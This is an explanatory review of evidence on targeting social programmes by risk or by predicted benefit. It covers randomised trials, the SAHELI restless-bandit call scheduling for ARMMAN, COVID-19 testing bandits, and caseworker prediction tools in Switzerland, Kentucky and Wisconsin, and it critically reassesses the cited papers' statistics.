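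A newer study, *Estimating heterogeneous treatment effects from randomised trials* (2026), compares the two approaches in a wider range of simulated trials. Some use a constant change in odds, as the simple model assumes, while others make the treatment more or less effective as baseline risk rises. An agency rarely knows which of these conditions holds, so it needs to test both kinds of model on people whose data weren't used to fit them.

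### Five trials with less data

*Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2025) repeated the comparison with data from five randomised trials. The trials tested grants to very poor households in India, an American job-training programme, small kindergarten classes in Tennessee, acupuncture for headaches, and a liquorice gargle to prevent sore throats after surgery. For each trial, Sharma and Wilder fitted one model to predict baseline risk and another to predict treatment effects, using doubly robust estimates. They then compared the average effect among the people each model would have chosen.

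People at higher risk tended to gain somewhat more in most of the trials, but the estimates were very uncertain, and job training showed no such pattern. Targeting by risk tended to do slightly better than a lottery, though the confidence intervals overlapped in every trial. Targeting by predicted benefit significantly outperformed targeting by risk only in the Tennessee trial, which was the largest, with 3,712 children. The other four had 236 to 796 participants.

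Trials of this size can often detect an average effect but not who gains most. The difference in effect between two halves of a sample has twice the standard error of the average effect, so detecting a difference as large as the average effect takes four times as many people, and detecting a difference half that size takes 16 times as many.

The study's strong result in favour of targeting by benefit comes from a simulation. Sharma and Wilder replaced each person's predicted effect with an estimate that included the person's own outcome in the trial. With these estimates, targeting by benefit significantly outperformed targeting by risk in all five trials. They acknowledge that no agency could know these outcomes in advance, and present the simulation as a stand-in for a much more accurate model.

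It may also exaggerate what an accurate model could achieve, because chance differences in outcomes can look like benefit. Suppose a treatment does nothing, half of all people recover anyway, and a trial treats half of its participants at random. Under this method, the estimated effect is +1 for treated people who recover and untreated people who stay ill, and −1 for everyone else. If an analyst ranks people by these estimates and averages the estimates over the top half, the treatment appears to raise recovery by 100 percentage points. According to its appendix, the paper uses observed outcomes both to rank people and to calculate the effects that score the ranking, so its simulated gains probably include some of this error.

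#### Adding confounding and a preference for the worse-off

The researchers also wanted to know how well targeting by benefit would work with ordinary agency records. They made the trial data resemble such records by deleting the treated people with the largest estimated effects and the untreated people with the smallest. They varied the share deleted from 5% to 40%.

With the features actually available, this gradually removed the advantage in Tennessee. It made little difference in most of the other trials, where the models had found hardly any signal. With simulated accuracy, targeting by benefit usually remained better even after heavy deletion. Sharma and Wilder conclude that large administrative datasets may be worth using despite some bias. But this depends on the simulated accuracy and on one pattern of confounding. Other patterns, such as caseworkers coaching the most motivated people,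 could lead a model to rank jobseekers in entirely the wrong order.

The researchers gave more weight to the gains of people at higher risk, to represent a preference for the worse-off. They then looked for the point where targeting by risk began to do better than targeting by benefit. The table gives this point, with 10% of the data deleted, as the weight on someone at the 75th percentile of risk divided by the weight on someone at the 25th. The researchers searched ratios up to about 100.

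| Trial | Participants | Ratio needed with actual features | Ratio needed with simulated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants in India | 796 | 1 | 70 |
| Job training | 722 | None found | 26 |
| Small classes | 3,712 | 4.5 | None found |
| Acupuncture | 401 | 4.5 | 43 |
| Liquorice gargle | 236 | 1 | 55 |

A ratio of 1 means that targeting by risk did at least as well as targeting by benefit without any extra weight on the worse-off. With simulated accuracy, only an extreme preference for the worse-off would justify targeting by risk. With actual features, targeting by risk needed no extra weight in two of the trials, and a moderate preference was enough in two others. These ratios are rough, and in the job-training trial the result switches between "none found" and 1 as the researchers delete more data.

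### Cash transfers in Kenya

*Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2022) studied a larger intervention with a larger sample. GiveDirectly, a charity that Niehaus co-founded, gave about $1,000, or three-quarters of an average household's yearly spending, to every household with a thatched roof in randomly selected villages in western Kenya. The researchers surveyed households between 9 and 31 months after the transfers were scheduled to start and analysed 4,749 eligible households.

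They used 16 features, such as household size and ownership of livestock, to predict how much each household would consume per person without the money and how much the money would raise its total consumption. Only 26% of the half predicted to respond most were also in the half predicted to be most deprived.

Without the transfer, the most deprived half consumed 45% less per person than the most responsive half. But the transfer raised household consumption by 64% more in the most responsive half than in the most deprived half. The gap between the two effects was about half the size of the average effect, although its main confidence interval just included zero. A separate test rejected the hypothesis that the transfer affected everyone's consumption equally. For assets and income, the gaps were smaller and the same test found no clear evidence that effects varied.

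The trade-off depends partly on what the researchers measured. Household size best predicted both deprivation and response, because larger households consumed more per person and gained more in total from a transfer of fixed size. The two halves gained equally on an index of food security, which included questions about skipped meals, but the most responsive half gained about twice as much in total food consumption. Haushofer and colleagues prefer the total because every household received the same amount, but an agency that wants to reduce hunger might reasonably prefer the index.

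They also calculated which half an inequality-averse planner should choose. Their planner values a person's consumption y at (1 − e^(−αy)) / α, where a higher α gives more weight to gains for the poor. For consumption, the planner prefers the most responsive half until α reaches about 0.012. A person with that α would accept $36 for certain instead of an even chance of $100 or nothing. The published article, *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (2025), concludes that targeting deprivation alone is unattractive unless the planner's preferences are "extremely redistributive".

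A rough check with the group averages suggests a smaller difference between the two halves. Under logarithmic utility, a common assumption in economics, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. Dividing each half's average gain by its average consumption per person then gives the most deprived half a welfare gain about 10% larger. The researchers calculated household by household, which can change the answer, but the small difference is a reason to be cautious about how strongly the data favour the responsive half.

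In the Kenyan study, a causal forest outperformed ordinary regression. The households the forest selected gained 25% more than those the regression selected, and the regression predicted more than twice the gain that its households actually had. This is consistent with the student-aid result, because the simple model there estimated a single effect, while the regression in Kenya let the effect vary with every feature and pair of features and had nothing to stop it from fitting noise.

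The pattern may not hold for other cash programmes. Haushofer and colleagues cite a study in Niger that found no evidence of a trade-off between deprivation and impact.

### Helping the worst-off when they gain less

A trial can show that the worst-off do not gain most from a programme, as the New York trial did for students who were unlikely to file. Putting the worst-off first even if they gain less is a choice of values, which no trial can refute.

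There are good arguments for that choice. The same gain may matter more to someone who has less, and a planner can account for this by giving that person's gain more weight. Some people also believe that those in greatest need have a claim to help regardless of how much it achieves in total. Weighting outcomes does not capture this belief, and Sharma and Wilder accept that targeting vulnerability directly may be more appropriate for a policymaker who holds it.

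People may gain little from a programme because they are disadvantaged. In Kenya, households headed by widows and those with few working-age adults seemed to gain less from the transfers. Haushofer and colleagues warn that selecting people by their response could deepen existing inequalities, because groups that face discrimination may be less able to use help. They suggest that such households might need larger or longer support, or a different kind of programme. A trial that finds small gains from one programme does not show that these households would gain little from other help.

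An agency that accepts these arguments can express what it gives up as a ratio, which officials can then defend in public. An employment office that coaches group A, for 2 extra jobs instead of 15, treats a job for someone in A as worth at least 7.5 jobs in B. If a college reminds the half of its students less likely to apply, it gains about 20 applications per 1,000 students instead of 49, a ratio of about 2.5.

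Official guidance sometimes leaves unresolved whether to target by risk or by benefit. Liu and colleagues quote advice to American courts that any conditions of pretrial release should be the least restrictive that reasonably assure court appearance and community safety. Other guidance directs limited resources to the people "assessed as the least likely to succeed". The two recommendations conflict if supervision helps people at moderate risk most.

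### Trials that still put need first

Agencies may refuse a trial because it could deny help to people in serious need. Newer designs reduce this problem. *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (2025) describes a trial for people at risk of returning to jail. The outreach team could contact only a limited number of people each month, and the trial used all of that capacity, so it did not withhold any available help. The researchers divided people into tiers by predicted risk and set up a comparable control group so they could look for effects at different levels of risk, partly because people at moderate risk might respond better than those at the highest risk.

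Lee, Sundberg and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Treatment Effects during Resource Allocation via Priority-Queue Randomization*, propose a design for programmes with waiting lists and illustrate it with data from an American housing programme. The agency assigns applicants to priority queues by lottery, with odds that depend on their risk scores. For example, it might put 90% of high-risk applicants and 30% of lower-risk applicants in the fastest queue. Most early places would still go to people in greatest need, but some people in each risk group would wait longer, and the agency could compare their outcomes with those of people in the same group who were served sooner.

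If the timing of applications is unrelated to how applicants would fare, the design makes receiving housing effectively random among people with the same score. Otherwise, Lee and colleagues use the queue lottery to estimate the effect only for people whose place in the queue determined whether they received housing. This estimate would exclude applicants who would have received housing from any queue, who may include the people in greatest need.

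## Field trials of bandits in health and employment programmes

The student-aid and cash-transfer trials compared rules that choose people once, but a programme that telephones patients has to choose again every week. The restless bandit models this problem as a planner sharing a few interventions among many people whose condition changes whether or not anyone intervenes. Its best-tested use is SAHELI, a system that scheduled health workers' calls for the Indian non-profit ARMMAN from April 2022.

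ARMMAN sends pregnant women and new mothers a weekly recorded health message until the child is a year old. About 90% of the women live below the World Bank's poverty line, and roughly 22% drop out within three months. Health workers can phone a few hundred women a week to encourage them to keep listening. According to Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Decisions and Deployment*, SAHELI served more than 350,000 women during a project that ended in summer 2025.

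### How SAHELI chooses whom to call

The model classes a woman as engaged in a given week if she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds, and as not engaged otherwise. The reward is 1 for each engaged woman and 0 for everyone else. The model uses four probabilities for each woman, which give her chance of being engaged the next week from each of the two states, with and without a call.

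Finding the best schedule for thousands of women at once is computationally intractable, so SAHELI uses an approximation called the Whittle index, which scores each woman separately. The index is based on a hypothetical subsidy that the planner earns for each week it doesn't call a woman. The larger the subsidy, the less worthwhile it is to call her, and her index is the subsidy at which calling and not calling are equally good. Each week the health workers call the women with the highest indices.

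The calculation is short if calls affect only women who are not engaged. Let p₀ be such a woman's chance of being engaged next week without a call, q₀ her chance with a call, and p₁ the chance that an engaged woman stays engaged. A discount factor γ, here 0.9, makes a week of listening next week worth slightly less than one now. Let D be the value of being engaged instead of not engaged. It consists of one week of listening now plus the better chance of listening later:

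D = 1 + γ(p₁ − p₀)D, so D = 1 / [1 − γ(p₁ − p₀)].

A call raises the chance of being engaged next week by q₀ − p₀, so the index is

W = γ(q₀ − p₀) / [1 − γ(p₁ − p₀)].

Take three women who did not listen this week, with invented probabilities.

| Woman | Returns without a call (p₀) | Returns with a call (q₀) | Stays engaged once engaged (p₁) | Whittle index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 10% | 85% | 0.16 |
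| B | 10% | 40% | 90% | 0.96 |
| C | 60% | 90% | 70% | 0.30 |

A risk score would pick A, who is the most likely to miss next week's message but hardly responds to calls. A rule that looked only one week ahead could not separate B from C, since a call raises each woman's chance by 30 percentage points. The index favours B because she tends to stay in whichever state she is in, while C often comes back without a call. In simulations reported in *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Mate, Madaan and colleagues, 2021), a rule that looked one week ahead sometimes did worse than choosing women at random.

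Unlike a risk score, the index includes a treatment effect, q₀ − p₀, which is the hardest part to estimate because the old records contained few calls. Mate and colleagues used data on 4,238 women who had enrolled in 2020. They sorted the women into 40 clusters by how their listening changed without calls, then pooled the results of past calls within each cluster. A few clusters still lacked enough data on calls, so the researchers filled the gaps with a rule of thumb. The system therefore had much better evidence on who would stop listening than on who would respond to a call.

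### Trials that measured listening

The first trial began in April 2021 and lasted seven weeks. Mate and colleagues randomly divided 23,003 women into three groups. In one, the health workers called women with the highest Whittle indices. In another, they made the same number of calls, about 225 a week, in order of enrolment. Women in the third group received no scheduled calls, though anyone in the trial could request one.

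The outcome was the number of "engagement drops", counted by adding up how far engagement was below its starting level each week. A woman who was engaged at the start and then missed five weeks counts as five drops. The group without scheduled calls had 1,944 drops. The algorithm prevented 622 of these, or 32.0% (p = 0.044), while calls in rotation prevented 101, or 5.2% (p = 0.740). Each call added about 0.4 weeks of listening under the algorithm and 0.06 under rotation.

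The algorithm reduced drops by 28.3% compared with rotation (p = 0.098). Mate and colleagues call this significant at the 10% level, but it is not significant at the conventional 5% level. The published regression coefficient for this comparison, −0.0068, seems to have a misplaced decimal point, since the other two coefficients imply about −0.068. The trial gives reasonable evidence that the algorithm's calls kept women listening, and weaker evidence that the algorithm chose whom to call better than a fixed order would.

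Rotation was also a weak comparison. In the first week, all of the algorithm's calls went to women who were not engaged, while 36% of the calls under rotation went to women who already were. A clerk could avoid those calls by phoning only women who had missed the previous week's messages, and a trial of the algorithm against that rule would show how much the rest of the model adds.

Mate and colleagues also report that 31.2% of the non-engaged women whom the algorithm chose in the first week were engaged by week seven, compared with 13.7% of those chosen by rotation. Like the number of jobs found after coaching, these figures include people who would have come back anyway, so the comparison between whole groups is better evidence.

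#### Fitting the model to the decision

The researchers then changed how the system learned. In two-stage learning, a model first predicts each woman's probabilities as accurately as possible, and a separate step turns the predictions into indices. But many prediction errors don't change who gets a call. Suppose there is one call to make in the example above. If the model overstates C's response by 10 points, her index rises from 0.30 to 0.40 and the call still goes to B. If the two indices were close, the same error could send the call to the wrong person.

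Decision-focused learning fits the model to the quality of the resulting choices. In each round of training, the program predicts the probabilities P, computes the indices W, and derives the policy π, which specifies whom to call. It then uses off-policy evaluation to estimate from old records how much listening that policy would have produced, and adjusts the model's weights w to raise the estimate V. The adjustment follows from the chain rule:

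dV/dw = (dV/dπ) × (dπ/dW) × (dW/dP) × (dP/dw).

Two of these links are hard to differentiate. A small change in an index usually leaves the list of women unchanged but occasionally swaps one woman for another, so there is no useful slope. In *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, Wang, Verma and colleagues (2022) replaced the hard cut-off with a smooth one that gives each woman a probability of a call. They also rewrote the index as the solution to a set of linear equations, which has a derivative. In their tests on past data and in simulation, two-stage learning predicted more accurately than decision-focused learning but led to worse decisions.

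Decision-focused learning still depends on an estimate from past calls, which has the usual weaknesses, so it needed its own trial. Verma and colleagues describe a trial with 9,000 women in three equal groups. Two groups received 300 calls a week for six weeks, one group under each kind of learning, and the third received none.

| Trial | How the programme chose women to call | Engagement drops prevented | Drops in the group without scheduled calls | Reduction |
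|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Whittle index, two-stage learning | 622 | 1,944 | 32.0% |
| First | Rotation | 101 | 1,944 | 5.2% |
| Second | Whittle index, decision-focused learning | 560 | 1,765 | 31.7% |
| Second | Whittle index, two-stage learning | 181 | 1,765 | 10.3% |

Decision-focused learning did better than two-stage learning in the second trial, although Verma and colleagues give no p-value for the difference. The trial had no rotation group, so it compares two versions of the algorithm only with each other and with no calls. Two-stage learning did much worse than it had in the first trial, despite more calls to a smaller group. The model, the women and the number of calls all differed between the trials, and chance may also have affected the results. A single trial lasting a few weeks is therefore a poor guide to how much the same method will gain next time.

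### From listening to health

ARMMAN aims to improve the health of mothers and babies. Listening is a surrogate outcome, which researchers measure because the real outcome comes later or is harder to observe. Women who listen regularly may be healthier only because they have more schooling or more time. For listening to work as a reward, the extra listening that a call produces must improve health.

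Earlier studies of ARMMAN's messages, including a randomised trial, found that they improved mothers' knowledge of infant care. This is a good reason to send the messages, but it does not show how much a woman who already hears some of them benefits from listening a little more, especially as the programme repeats important advice.

The reward also counts every woman's listening equally. ARMMAN gives each woman a risk score from 0 to 3, with one point each for little schooling, low income and not owning the phone. Jain, Varakantham and colleagues (2024) found in *IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health* that a large share of calls went to women who scored 0 or 1. ARMMAN's staff thought these women had other sources of help and less to gain. The algorithm followed its reward and had no information about how much a week of listening would improve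 each woman's health.

Changing the reward by hand proved difficult. Jain and colleagues tried giving low-risk women the same reward whether they listened or not, so calling them could not increase the reward. In simulation, 388 of the 597 high-risk women then had no chance of a call, because the algorithm concentrated on those whose listening it could raise most. The researchers' method starts from a manager's instruction, such as "move calls from low-risk to high-risk women", and finds a reward that would produce those choices. This left only 7 high-risk women without a chance of a call. But when a manager's instruction sent 25% more calls to less educated mothers, their listening rose by only 0.4%. The change would be worthwhile only if listening does these mothers much more good than it does others, which the simulation could not test.

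#### An inconclusive first survey

Dasgupta, Hegde and colleagues (2024), in *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions*, looked for effects on health knowledge and behaviour among 60,464 women. They randomly split the women in half and used an algorithm to choose whom to call in each half, but health workers made the calls in only one. Among women who later answered a survey, the calls added about 89 seconds of listening over the next 12 messages, with a 95% confidence interval of 46 to 133 seconds.

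The health results were much less clear. Interviewers tried to reach 6,448 women for a 20-question survey, and 3,376 answered. The researchers concentrated on 218 called women whose listening had risen relative to other women's, and matched them to uncalled women. Even in this group, the difference in total score had a p-value of 0.13, and the differences were smaller among all the matched women who answered. Selecting the 218 for their increased listening also biases the comparison in favour of the calls, because some women listen more for reasons of their own, such as a new interest in the baby's health, that could improve their answers too.

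#### The larger study

Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Listenership*, repeated the study with 34,453 women who had enrolled in three successive months, using decision-focused learning and clearer questions. They again ran the algorithm on both halves and compared the women it picked in each. This is more precise than comparing the whole halves, because most women in the called half never receive a call and so add noise to the estimate. The interviewers did not know which women had received calls, and 1,554 women completed an interview.

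The study reports gains on three questions for women who enrolled in the first two months.

| Question | Score without a call | Score with a call | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still taking iron pills after delivery | 23.4% | 28.3% | 0.098 |
| Still taking calcium pills after delivery | 24.4% | 30.6% | 0.041 |
| Baby's weight at birth | 76.6% | 83.6% | 0.008 |

Dasgupta and colleagues describe all three gains as statistically significant, but the result for iron is not significant at the 5% level. The number of questions also matters, though the paper gives it as 23 in the text and 22 in the results, and its breakdown by type adds up to 21. If the calls had no effect, 22 independent questions would still produce two or more p-values below 0.05 about 30% of the time. None of the three gains has a p-value below 0.0023, the threshold set by a simple correction that divides 0.05 by the number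 of questions.

The birth-weight result is especially hard to interpret. Dasgupta and colleagues present it as a measure of mothers' knowledge, but they count an answer as correct only if the baby weighed 2.5 or more, presumably in kilograms. A mother who accurately reported a weight of 2.2 would score zero. A separate question asked whether mothers knew the weight, and 99% of both groups said yes. The seven-point gain therefore seems to reflect heavier babies, not better-informed mothers. That would be an important health benefit, but it is surprisingly large for a single phone call, so it could plausibly be due to chance or a difference between the groups.

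Women who enrolled in the third month showed no significant difference in their answers, even though the calls had increased their listening. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that these women already listened enough to pick up the repeated advice. If so, the value of extra listening depends on how much a woman already hears, and a policy rewarded equally for every engaged week will sometimes use calls to increase listening that does nothing for health. Verma and colleagues' later overview reports the three gains without mentioning the women who enrolled in the third month.

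Non-response weakens the comparison further. The algorithm picked 4,495 women in each half. In the called half, 3,469 answered the health worker's call, and the researchers surveyed only women from this group. They could not exclude women in the other half who would not have answered, because nobody had tried to call them. After the researchers excluded women who had given birth too early, 701 of 1,496 called women and 850 of 1,901 uncalled women answered the survey.

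To make the groups comparable, the researchers paired women from the same month whose Whittle indices differed by less than 0.01. But two women with the same index may differ in how readily they answer the phone, and those who answer may be more likely to take their pills. Suppose 15% of the uncalled women interviewed would have ignored a health worker's call, and such women take calcium half as often as the rest. This alone would create a gap of about two points, a third of the reported gain. A safer analysis would keep every woman the algorithm picked, whether or not she answered the health worker. The estimated effect would be smaller, but the researchers could scale it up by dividing it by the share who answered.

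Even without these problems, the study would test the calls, not the algorithm's choice of whom to call. It compares women who were called with similar women whom the algorithm also picked but who were not called. If a call helped every woman equally, choosing women by lottery would have produced the same gain. Dasgupta and colleagues say they used only a no-call comparison because earlier trials had tested the algorithm against other methods, but those trials measured listening. To find out whether the algorithm improves health more than a simpler rule, ARMMAN would need to give another group the same number of calls under that rule and the same survey afterwards.

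### Bandits that governments used for COVID-19 testing

A COVID-19 test, like a tax audit, does not change what it detects, so a good prediction is enough to choose whom to test. This makes testing programmes easier to evaluate than health calls. Greece could estimate the gains from Eva, its border-testing bandit, without running a trial against random testing.

In *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*, Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues use inverse-probability weighting to estimate how many infections random testing would have found. If the testing system Eva gave a traveller a 50% chance of a test and random testing would have given 20%, an infection found in that traveller counts as 0.4 of an infection in the estimate for random testing.

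In August and September 2020, Eva found an estimated 1.85 times as many infections as random testing would have. In October, when Greece could test 31% of arrivals instead of 18%, the ratio fell to 1.36. Targeting helps less as the share of arrivals tested rises, and it makes no difference if everyone is tested.

Many countries set border rules using published figures for cases, deaths or positive tests in the traveller's country of origin. Eva found 1.25 to 1.45 times as many infections as policies based on these figures would have found in the peak season, and 1.09 to 1.14 times as many in October. An agency that already uses a sensible rule should expect gains closer to these than to the gains over random testing. The published figures did badly partly because they were almost useless for identifying countries whose travellers had high infection rates. Eva also reserved some tests for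 types of traveller for which it had little data, and it discarded results more than 16 days old because infection rates could rise quickly.

#### Door-to-door testing in California

Santa Clara County ran a field comparison of ways to choose neighbourhoods for door-to-door COVID-19 testing. Community health workers offered the tests in East San Jose from December 2020 to February 2021. Chugg, Lu and colleagues (2021) report results for three methods in *Evaluation of Allocation Schemes of COVID-19 Testing Resources*.

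The first method sent workers to the areas with the most new cases per person. The second was a bandit method that ranks areas by an upper confidence bound, the highest infection rate that is plausible given the data. If one area has 1 positive result in 10 tests and another has 10 in 100, both rates are 10%, but the upper bounds are about 45% and 18%, so the method sends workers to the first area. On other days the workers chose areas themselves, using local knowledge.

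| Method | Tests with a clear result | Positive results | Visits that led to a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most new cases | 153 | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Upper confidence bound | 195 | 10.8% | 23.4% |
| Workers' local knowledge | 361 | 6.4% | 50.5% |

The bandit method had the highest share of positive tests, but residents were much more willing to take a test when workers had used local knowledge to choose the area. Multiplying the last two columns gives roughly 2.5 infections found per 100 visits for the bandit method and 3.2 for local knowledge, ignoring visits with more than one test. The best method therefore depends on whether tests or workers' time is in shorter supply. The numbers are small, at about 21 and 23 infections, and the workers used local knowledge on separate days, so this comparison was not randomised. The county did use a lottery to assign teams to the other two methods.

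The county also kept a holdout group. For every area a team visited under the first two methods, the county left another high-ranking area, chosen at random, unvisited. The state's records of all tests, including those taken elsewhere, then showed whether the visits added tests or only replaced ones that residents would have taken anyway. On the bandit method's list, visited areas had 217 tests and unvisited areas had 114. The visits clearly increased testing, though Chugg and colleagues could not tell whether the visits reduced infections.

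#### Pop-up sites in Ohio

A later project in Columbus, Ohio, shows how little a bandit may learn in a short deployment. The state health department and the National Guard worked with universities and the city's libraries to run pop-up testing sites in 2021. In *Using Bandit Algorithms to Maximize SARS-CoV-2 Case-Finding*, Rayo, Faulkner and colleagues (2023) used Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible success rate at random for each site, based on the results so far, and picks the site with the highest draw. A site with few results has a wide range of plausible rates, so its draw is sometimes the highest and the site gets explored.

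The project held 16 testing events, but the algorithm chose locations only in the last two weeks, when it sent the team to four different libraries. The team's starting assumptions about each library carried as much weight as 20 to 60 tests, while an average event produced about 25. Since the team never returned to a library the algorithm had already picked, the project could hardly show whether learning improved the algorithm's choices. Rayo and colleagues treat the project as a feasibility study and say that measuring effectiveness would take a large trial that randomised whole sites or areas.

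### Job-search help for refugees in Jordan

Caria, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *An Adaptive Targeted Field Experiment*, used a bandit to assign job-search help to Syrian refugees and local jobseekers in Jordan. The options were a small cash grant, information for jobseekers, psychological support, or no help. The algorithm learned which option seemed to work best for each group of people and assigned it more often to later participants in that group.

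Ordinary Thompson sampling quickly moves people towards the option that looks best, which helps participants but leaves few people in the other options for comparison. The researchers modified it into a "tempered" version that assigns a fixed share of people to the options with equal probability and the rest by Thompson sampling, so every option keeps receiving people.

All three kinds of help had small immediate effects on employment. Targeting raised employment by about one percentage point, a 20% increase because few people found work. After four months, the cash grant had a sizeable effect on the employment and earnings of the Syrians. But the algorithm learned from employment about six weeks after the help, so it could not respond to this later benefit by directing more people to cash. Early employment was a surrogate for lasting employment, much as listening is for health. Waiting four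 months for each result would have given a better reward but left the algorithm far fewer chances to adjust.

### Why adaptive data bias ordinary averages

Henderson and colleagues note that the plain average of an option's results is biased when a bandit collects the data. For example, suppose a form of job-search help has a true success rate of 50%. The programme tries it on one person, then tries it on a second if the first finds work and drops it otherwise.

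Half the time, the first person fails, data collection ends, and the recorded average stays at 0%. A quarter of the time both people succeed, for an average of 100%, and in the remaining quarter one succeeds and one fails, for an average of 50%. The expected average is therefore 37.5%, well below the true rate of 50%. It is too low because an early success leads to more data, which tend to correct an overestimate, but no further data are collected to correct the underestimate after an early failure.

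Inverse-probability weighting can remove this bias if the programme never drops an option. Suppose the second person has a 90% chance of getting the help after a success and a 10% chance after a failure. In expectation, the plain average is still only 40%, while the weighted estimate is 50%.

A minimum probability for every option, like the equal-chance share in Jordan, keeps the weights from growing too large. Ordinary confidence intervals can also be unreliable, because the number of people who receive an option depends on how earlier recipients fared. To test whether the options differ at all, analysts can hold everyone's outcome fixed, rerun the algorithm's lottery many times, and check how often a gap appears that is at least as large as the one observed.

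Changing conditions cause another error, even in large samples. Suppose two kinds of help are equally good, and 20% of people find work in spring and 40% in summer. A bandit splits 100 people evenly in spring, then happens to give the first kind to 90 out of 100 people in summer. The overall success rates are 33% for the first kind and 23% for the second. This gap of almost 10 points comes entirely from the season. Comparing people who enrolled in the same season removes the gap, as long as both options remained in use.

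An agency that mainly wants to know whether a bandit beats its present rule can avoid most of these problems by assigning people to the two policies by lottery at the start. The ordinary average for each group is then unbiased, however the bandit behaves within its own group, provided that one group's results do not affect the choices made in the other. The ARMMAN listening trials did this, so researchers could compare whole groups without weighting.

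## Trials and natural experiments in which officials receive a score

In most agencies, the official who receives a score can overrule it or leave it unread. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2023) points out that predicting a student's future performance does not improve it unless somebody acts, for example by arranging tutoring.

A score helps people only if an official reads it and makes a different decision because of it, the agency carries out that decision, and the action works for the people who receive it as a result. The effect can shrink at every step. Suppose an employment office offers its caseworkers predictions for 1,000 jobseekers. The caseworkers read 40% of the predictions and choose a different programme for a fifth of the people they read about. If the new programme raises those people's chance of finding work by 10 percentage points, 1,000 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.1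 = 8 more people find work.

If about half of the jobseekers would find work anyway, a trial would need roughly 61,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this gain. A smaller trial that measured only employment would probably detect no effect. Unless the office measured each step separately, it would not know whether the predictions were poor, the caseworkers ignored them, or the programmes did not work.

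Many tools add no new services and only change who receives the existing ones. If a score affects people only in this way, then

effect of the score = s × (average benefit for people who gain the service − average benefit lost by people who no longer receive it),

where s is the share of people who gain the service, which equals the share who lose it. Officials can follow an accurate risk score faithfully and still achieve nothing if the people it moves up the list benefit no more than those it moves down.

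### Swiss caseworkers and programme recommendations

In 2005 Switzerland tested a tool that tried to predict benefit instead of risk. It estimated how many months each jobseeker would spend in stable employment over the next year under each of six to eight options, including no programme for now (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner 2009, *Targeting Labour Market Programmes*). One jobseeker's estimates were 6.7 months with no programme, 6.1 with computer training and 2.7 with a job-search course. The researchers fitted the model to records of 460,442 jobseekers.

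The researchers randomly gave 146 caseworkers in 21 employment offices access to the tool and left 137 without it. They randomised caseworkers rather than clients because a caseworker who saw predictions for only some clients might apply what they learned to the others. They also calculated predictions for the control group's clients, but showed them to no one, to measure how often caseworkers would choose the recommended programme on their own.

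Caseworkers with access to the tool looked at its predictions for only 37% of their jobseekers, and 21 caseworkers never looked at any. Caseworkers with and without access chose the tool's top recommendation for the same share of jobseekers, 12%. Both groups chose one of the options the tool rated as significantly better than the rest for 29% of jobseekers. These comparisons leave out Geneva, where caseworkers hardly used the tool.

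Low readership alone does not explain the result. If reading a prediction had made caseworkers 10 percentage points more likely to follow it, the share following the tool would have been 3.7 points higher in the group with access. Behncke and colleagues used the same reasoning to estimate the effect of reading and found no reliable effect on programme choices or employment.

The control group's choices differed clearly from the recommendations, so caseworkers were not already making the recommended choices on their own. The researchers suggest that caseworkers trusted their own judgement more than the tool or saw it as a threat to their autonomy. Similar fears among Canadian staff helped stop a comparable system before anyone used it.

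Caseworkers may also have had goals for their clients other than months of employment, the only outcome the tool counted. In an earlier survey, about 40% said their main goal for low-skilled clients was to improve the clients' personal situation, while the law emphasises a rapid return to work.

The trial cannot show whether the recommendations were good, because caseworkers did not act on them. The recommendations were based on estimates from past programme choices, and hidden confounding could have made those estimates wrong. Behncke and colleagues propose paying caseworkers to follow the recommendations during a pilot, which would allow a test of the recommendations' effect.

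### Breaking ties by lottery in Kentucky

Kentucky's system for unemployed people left officials less choice. From October 1994, the state predicted how much of the unemployment benefit each new claimant would use and gave the claimant a score from 1 to 20. Local offices required those with the highest scores to attend employment services, such as job-search workshops, to keep receiving benefits.

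When an office did not have enough places for everyone with the same score, a lottery decided who had to attend. For example, if ten people had a score of 11 and seven places were left, the lottery selected seven and exempted the other three. *Is the Threat of Reemployment Services More Effective than the Services Themselves?* (Black, Smith and colleagues, 2002) used these ties as a randomised experiment. An agency can use this design without withholding a place from anyone with a higher score, and it has to choose among the tied people anyway.

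The lotteries assigned 1,236 claimants to services and exempted 745. Those who had to attend received benefits for about 2.2 fewer weeks and earned $1,054 more in the year after their claim began. They also received $143 less in benefits, which is less than the average weekly payment of $168, but this difference was not significant at the 5% level. Black and colleagues think the 2.2-week estimate is probably somewhat too high because the records missed some repeat claims. Running the system cost only about $12 per person, not counting longer training by outside providers.

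Much of the effect came before anyone attended a service. About 13% of the people required to attend stopped claiming after the first two weeks, around the time the letter about the requirement arrived, compared with 4% of the others. Most people were referred to services that took only four to six hours, but the prospect of attending seems to have been enough to make some people stop claiming.

The prediction was moderately accurate. Claimants selected by the model used 78% of their possible benefits, compared with 67% for random selection and 93% for perfect prediction. The requirement worked, but Black and colleagues found little sign that it worked better for claimants with higher predicted risk, so a lottery among all claimants might have saved as much money.

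This conclusion applies most directly to people near the cut-off. Most offices could serve everyone because Kentucky's economy was strong, and the lotteries covered only 2.6% of the people required to attend. Claimants in the lotteries had scores from 6 to 19, but the 286 groups of tied claimants had a median size of four, so the study could have missed a moderate relationship between score and benefit.

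The lotteries also let the researchers check estimates from ordinary records. When they compared all claimants and adjusted for their recorded characteristics, they estimated an earnings gain of $82 to $350, far below the experimental result.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System has predicted since 2012 whether pupils in grades 5 to 8 will finish high school on time. It involves no lottery. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) studied the predictions for about 215,000 eighth-grade students. Nearly 97% of students labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate-risk and fewer than 70% of those labelled high-risk.

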